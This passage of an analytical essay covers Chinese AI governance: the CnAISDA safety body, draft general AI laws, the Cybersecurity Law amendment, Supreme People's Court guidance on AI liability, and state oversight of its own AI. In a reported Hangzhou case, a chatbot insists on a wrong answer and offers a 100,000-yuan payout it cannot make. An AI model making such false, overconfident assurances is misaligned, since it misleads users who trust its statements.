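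In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an AI supervision system, which some Chinese experts took as a sign that a national AI safety institute was coming. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up competing institutions, and several websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that other countries' institutes had meanwhile formed an international network without China.

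The eventual solution was to include nearly everyone. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. One of its leading figures is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying has been its main public voice. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

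In October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Some members test models, but they do it separately. If CAICT found that a model could help someone make a toxin and the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that it couldn't, apparently nobody at CnAISDA would have the authority to settle the matter.

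Singer and colleagues think the design lets the government avoid choosing between rival institutions and keep its options open. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests that Chinese research institutions lack unified leadership on AI safety and that the government may not have decided what it wants. Both could be true, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing between institutions. The months of rivalry before the launch make it unlikely that the leadership had a finished plan.

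Other countries have this kind of fragmentation too. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on the planned US-China talks about AI safety, finds that both governments have overlapping authorities and that neither has a mature system. But if central direction gives China an advantage in dealing with dangerous AI, a national testing body would be an obvious place to use it, and CnAISDA was not a national testing body.

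### A general law, still in draft

Chinese scholars have written several unofficial drafts of the general AI law that the country still lacks. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its first draft in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and further versions in April 2024 and March 2025. Zhang Linghan led a separate proposal.

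Zhou's third version would require licences for high-risk uses of AI. According to AI Safety in China, it would also protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified security assessments. This protection could matter a lot in a system that relies on companies to test their own models, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that someone changed the results. The same version would let open-source developers train models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opted out.

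In October 2025 the legislature took a much smaller step and added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The revised law took effect in January 2026, as the law firm Merits & Tree reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI monthly"). Under the new Article 20, the state is to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and gives developers no new duties.

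The planning agency's promise of faster legislation in November 2026 was therefore the latest in a long series of signals, and legislators could choose between very different laws. Zhou, Zhang and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek contributed to an article in *Science* that argued for simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a single law, and recommended more caution with the most advanced models. A law that only merged the existing rules would simplify the work of companies' lawyers but do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

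The delay also has a plausible bureaucratic cause. A general law that required licences would have to settle which body issues them, and several agencies could claim that role. The CAC can avoid that argument by issuing another departmental rule. It can also amend such a rule without going to the legislature, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

### What the courts do in the meantime

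On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for judges on AI disputes, the *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on adjudicating disputes involving AI according to law"). In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Zhao explains that these opinions are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but courts give them considerable weight when applying existing law.

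Under Article 3, the person harmed must prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges must consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious the risks were, what the company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. They must also consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells patients that a surgeon has lost her licence. Under Article 7, she can send the provider her identity and preliminary evidence. If the provider then fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the false answers, it is liable for the resulting damage. A user who deliberately tricked the chatbot into defaming her would also be liable.

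The 2023 Measures treat the company as the producer of its chatbot's answers. The court instead borrows a rule for internet platforms, which generally become liable for a user's post if they ignore a complaint about it. The company therefore has duties to the CAC before launch, but its clearest duty to the surgeon begins when she complains. She might still win damages for earlier harm if she could prove fault under Article 3, but she would need evidence that only the company has.

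A case from Hangzhou shows how hard it can be to get compensation for a chatbot's errors. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, the chatbot said it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan after the chatbot admitted the mistake and advised him to sue. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise for itself or for the company, and the provider did not have to pay.

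The rules are stricter for AI in physical products. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) ("Translating the rules") that self-driving cars fall under product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. If a car only assists its driver, the driver and manufacturer share responsibility. A court divides the damages according to each one's share of responsibility, or equally if it can't tell who contributed more.

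Sun explains the difference by saying that generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly injure people. This reasoning suits Liang's chatbot, but it suits an agent that deletes a company's files or pays a fraudster less well, because such an agent causes the loss directly, even though it is software.

Courts may excuse developers who provide open-source code modules free of charge and have explained the modules' functions and security risks, according to the court's own newspaper in *以人为本智能向善* (2026) ("People first, AI for good"). Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told CCTV News that the exemption exists partly because these developers cannot control how others use their work. TC260 had described the same lack of control as a risk of open models. The exemption is among the articles on intellectual property, so it may not protect a developer whose model somebody retrains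 to write malware.

The drafting resembled what Sheehan found at the CAC. Officials at the court cited Xi and the five-year plan as the basis for their work, but neither was specific enough to settle how to divide the cost of a car crash. To work out such details, they studied earlier judgments and foreign law, and consulted lower courts, companies, scholars and government departments, as the court's newspaper reported in *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) ("Technology is no 'exemption card'"). They left out two disputed questions: whether AI-generated works can have copyright, and whether companies may train models on other people's works without permission.

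### Censorship, growth or safety?

Observers who think information control comes first can point to Toutiao, the CAC's leading role and the political questions in the filing tests. They would expect the strictest duties for AI systems whose output the public can see, and few duties elsewhere. The 2023 Measures fit this expectation well. They exempt internal use, and their drafters relaxed the accuracy requirement but not the ban on inciting subversion.

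This explanation does not easily account for rules on couriers' working hours, hotel prices and lonely users of companion apps, none of which threatens the Party's account of events. It also fits poorly with open weights, since a government that put information control above everything else would at least hesitate to let people download and retrain models. But the CAC can still stop companies from offering an unfiled version to the Chinese public, so open weights weaken political control less inside China than abroad.

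Others believe that economic development comes first and that the rules are adjusted to suit it. Recent evidence supports this view: the Cybersecurity Law's article places no duties on developers, liability depends on fault, and CnAISDA does no testing. Shen said the biggest dispute over the court's opinions was about the fear of holding back industry, and added that a lack of development was the greatest danger to *anquan*. Dang (2026) reported in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* that the court's president told the legislature in March 2026 that judges had understood the "margin for error" that innovation needs.

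The authorities do not seem to put growth first every time, though. They blocked the country's most popular news app and stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020, and companies have to wait months for a filing number. The explanation fits some periods better than others. From 2020 to 2022 regulators were willing to hurt large technology companies, but by mid-2023 they were easing the rules for AI as the leadership tried to revive the economy after the pandemic. On this view, regulators could become strict again for a time if growth recovers or a company becomes too independent.

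The argument that concern about safety is real and growing rests on what officials and their advisers write, from the 2024 framework to the *Qiushi* essay. Some advisers are clearly sincere. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". If the leadership shared this view, it would probably impose burdensome duties on the developers of the most advanced models and fund a body that can test those models.

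Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the World AI Conference the following month would show how seriously leaders took the subject. The evidence was mixed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing extreme risks. Companies renewed their voluntary safety pledges, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first round, did not. The government's main announcements were about international cooperation and the spread of AI.

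The state's desire to control information best explains which duties it enforces, while economic needs explain much of their timing and strictness. Concern about safety has so far produced few duties, though the general law could add more. Of these three motives, only safety would give the state a reason to require tests for dangerous abilities, since such tests would slow developers down and do little for censorship.

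### Who checks the state's own AI

While drafting the rules on recommendation algorithms, the CAC heard from an expert who pointed to New York City's public directory of algorithms. Sheehan thinks this may have inspired the Chinese registry, though a Chinese legal scholar had called for one as early as 2016. Unlike the Chinese registry, which lists companies' algorithms, the New York directory lists those that the city's own agencies use, for example to assess teachers.

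A police force could use AI to predict who will join a protest, and the system could wrongly pick out a teacher. The police would not need a model filing for the system because it is not a service to the public, and the teacher might never learn that it exists. Zhou's third draft law would require public bodies that use AI to have some form of ethics review, but the reviewers would presumably be part of the same state.

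The teacher could try to sue, since Chinese citizens can take government agencies to court, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Party. In March 2026, the president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, pledged in the court's work report to uphold the Party's "absolute leadership". Senior Party leaders are among those who review that report before he delivers it (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*). Judges may well be fair in a dispute between Liang and a technology company, but they are in a much weaker position to rule against a surveillance system that the Party wants.

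Journalists and auditors can't fill the gap. *Renwu* could expose Meituan, but China restricts what non-state media may publish about government actions, and censors removed *Renwu*'s interview with a doctor who had warned about the coronavirus. The National Audit Office is part of the State Council, so it isn't independent of the government. An outside auditor would need access to the police system, and none of the AI rules gives anyone independent of the state a right to that access.

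A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that regulators learn quickly in other ways, and that a parliament that spent four years on one careful law might have regulated the wrong technology. Chinese regulators often issue a rough rule, see how it works and replace it. In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most popular download in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the CAC had a rule on fake video by November. That rule was vague about what companies had to label, but the 2022 rules on deep synthesis were more precise, and the 2025 labelling standard specifies the height of the letters in a label. The algorithm registry also began as a simple record and became part of a process that can keep a chatbot off the market.

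This is a strength, and Sheehan thinks it is often deliberate. But regulators can correct only the mistakes they hear about. The CAC pays close attention to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. This is partly why the rules include a clause for couriers. If the police system keeps misidentifying people, those who notice will find it much harder to publish a magazine article about it.
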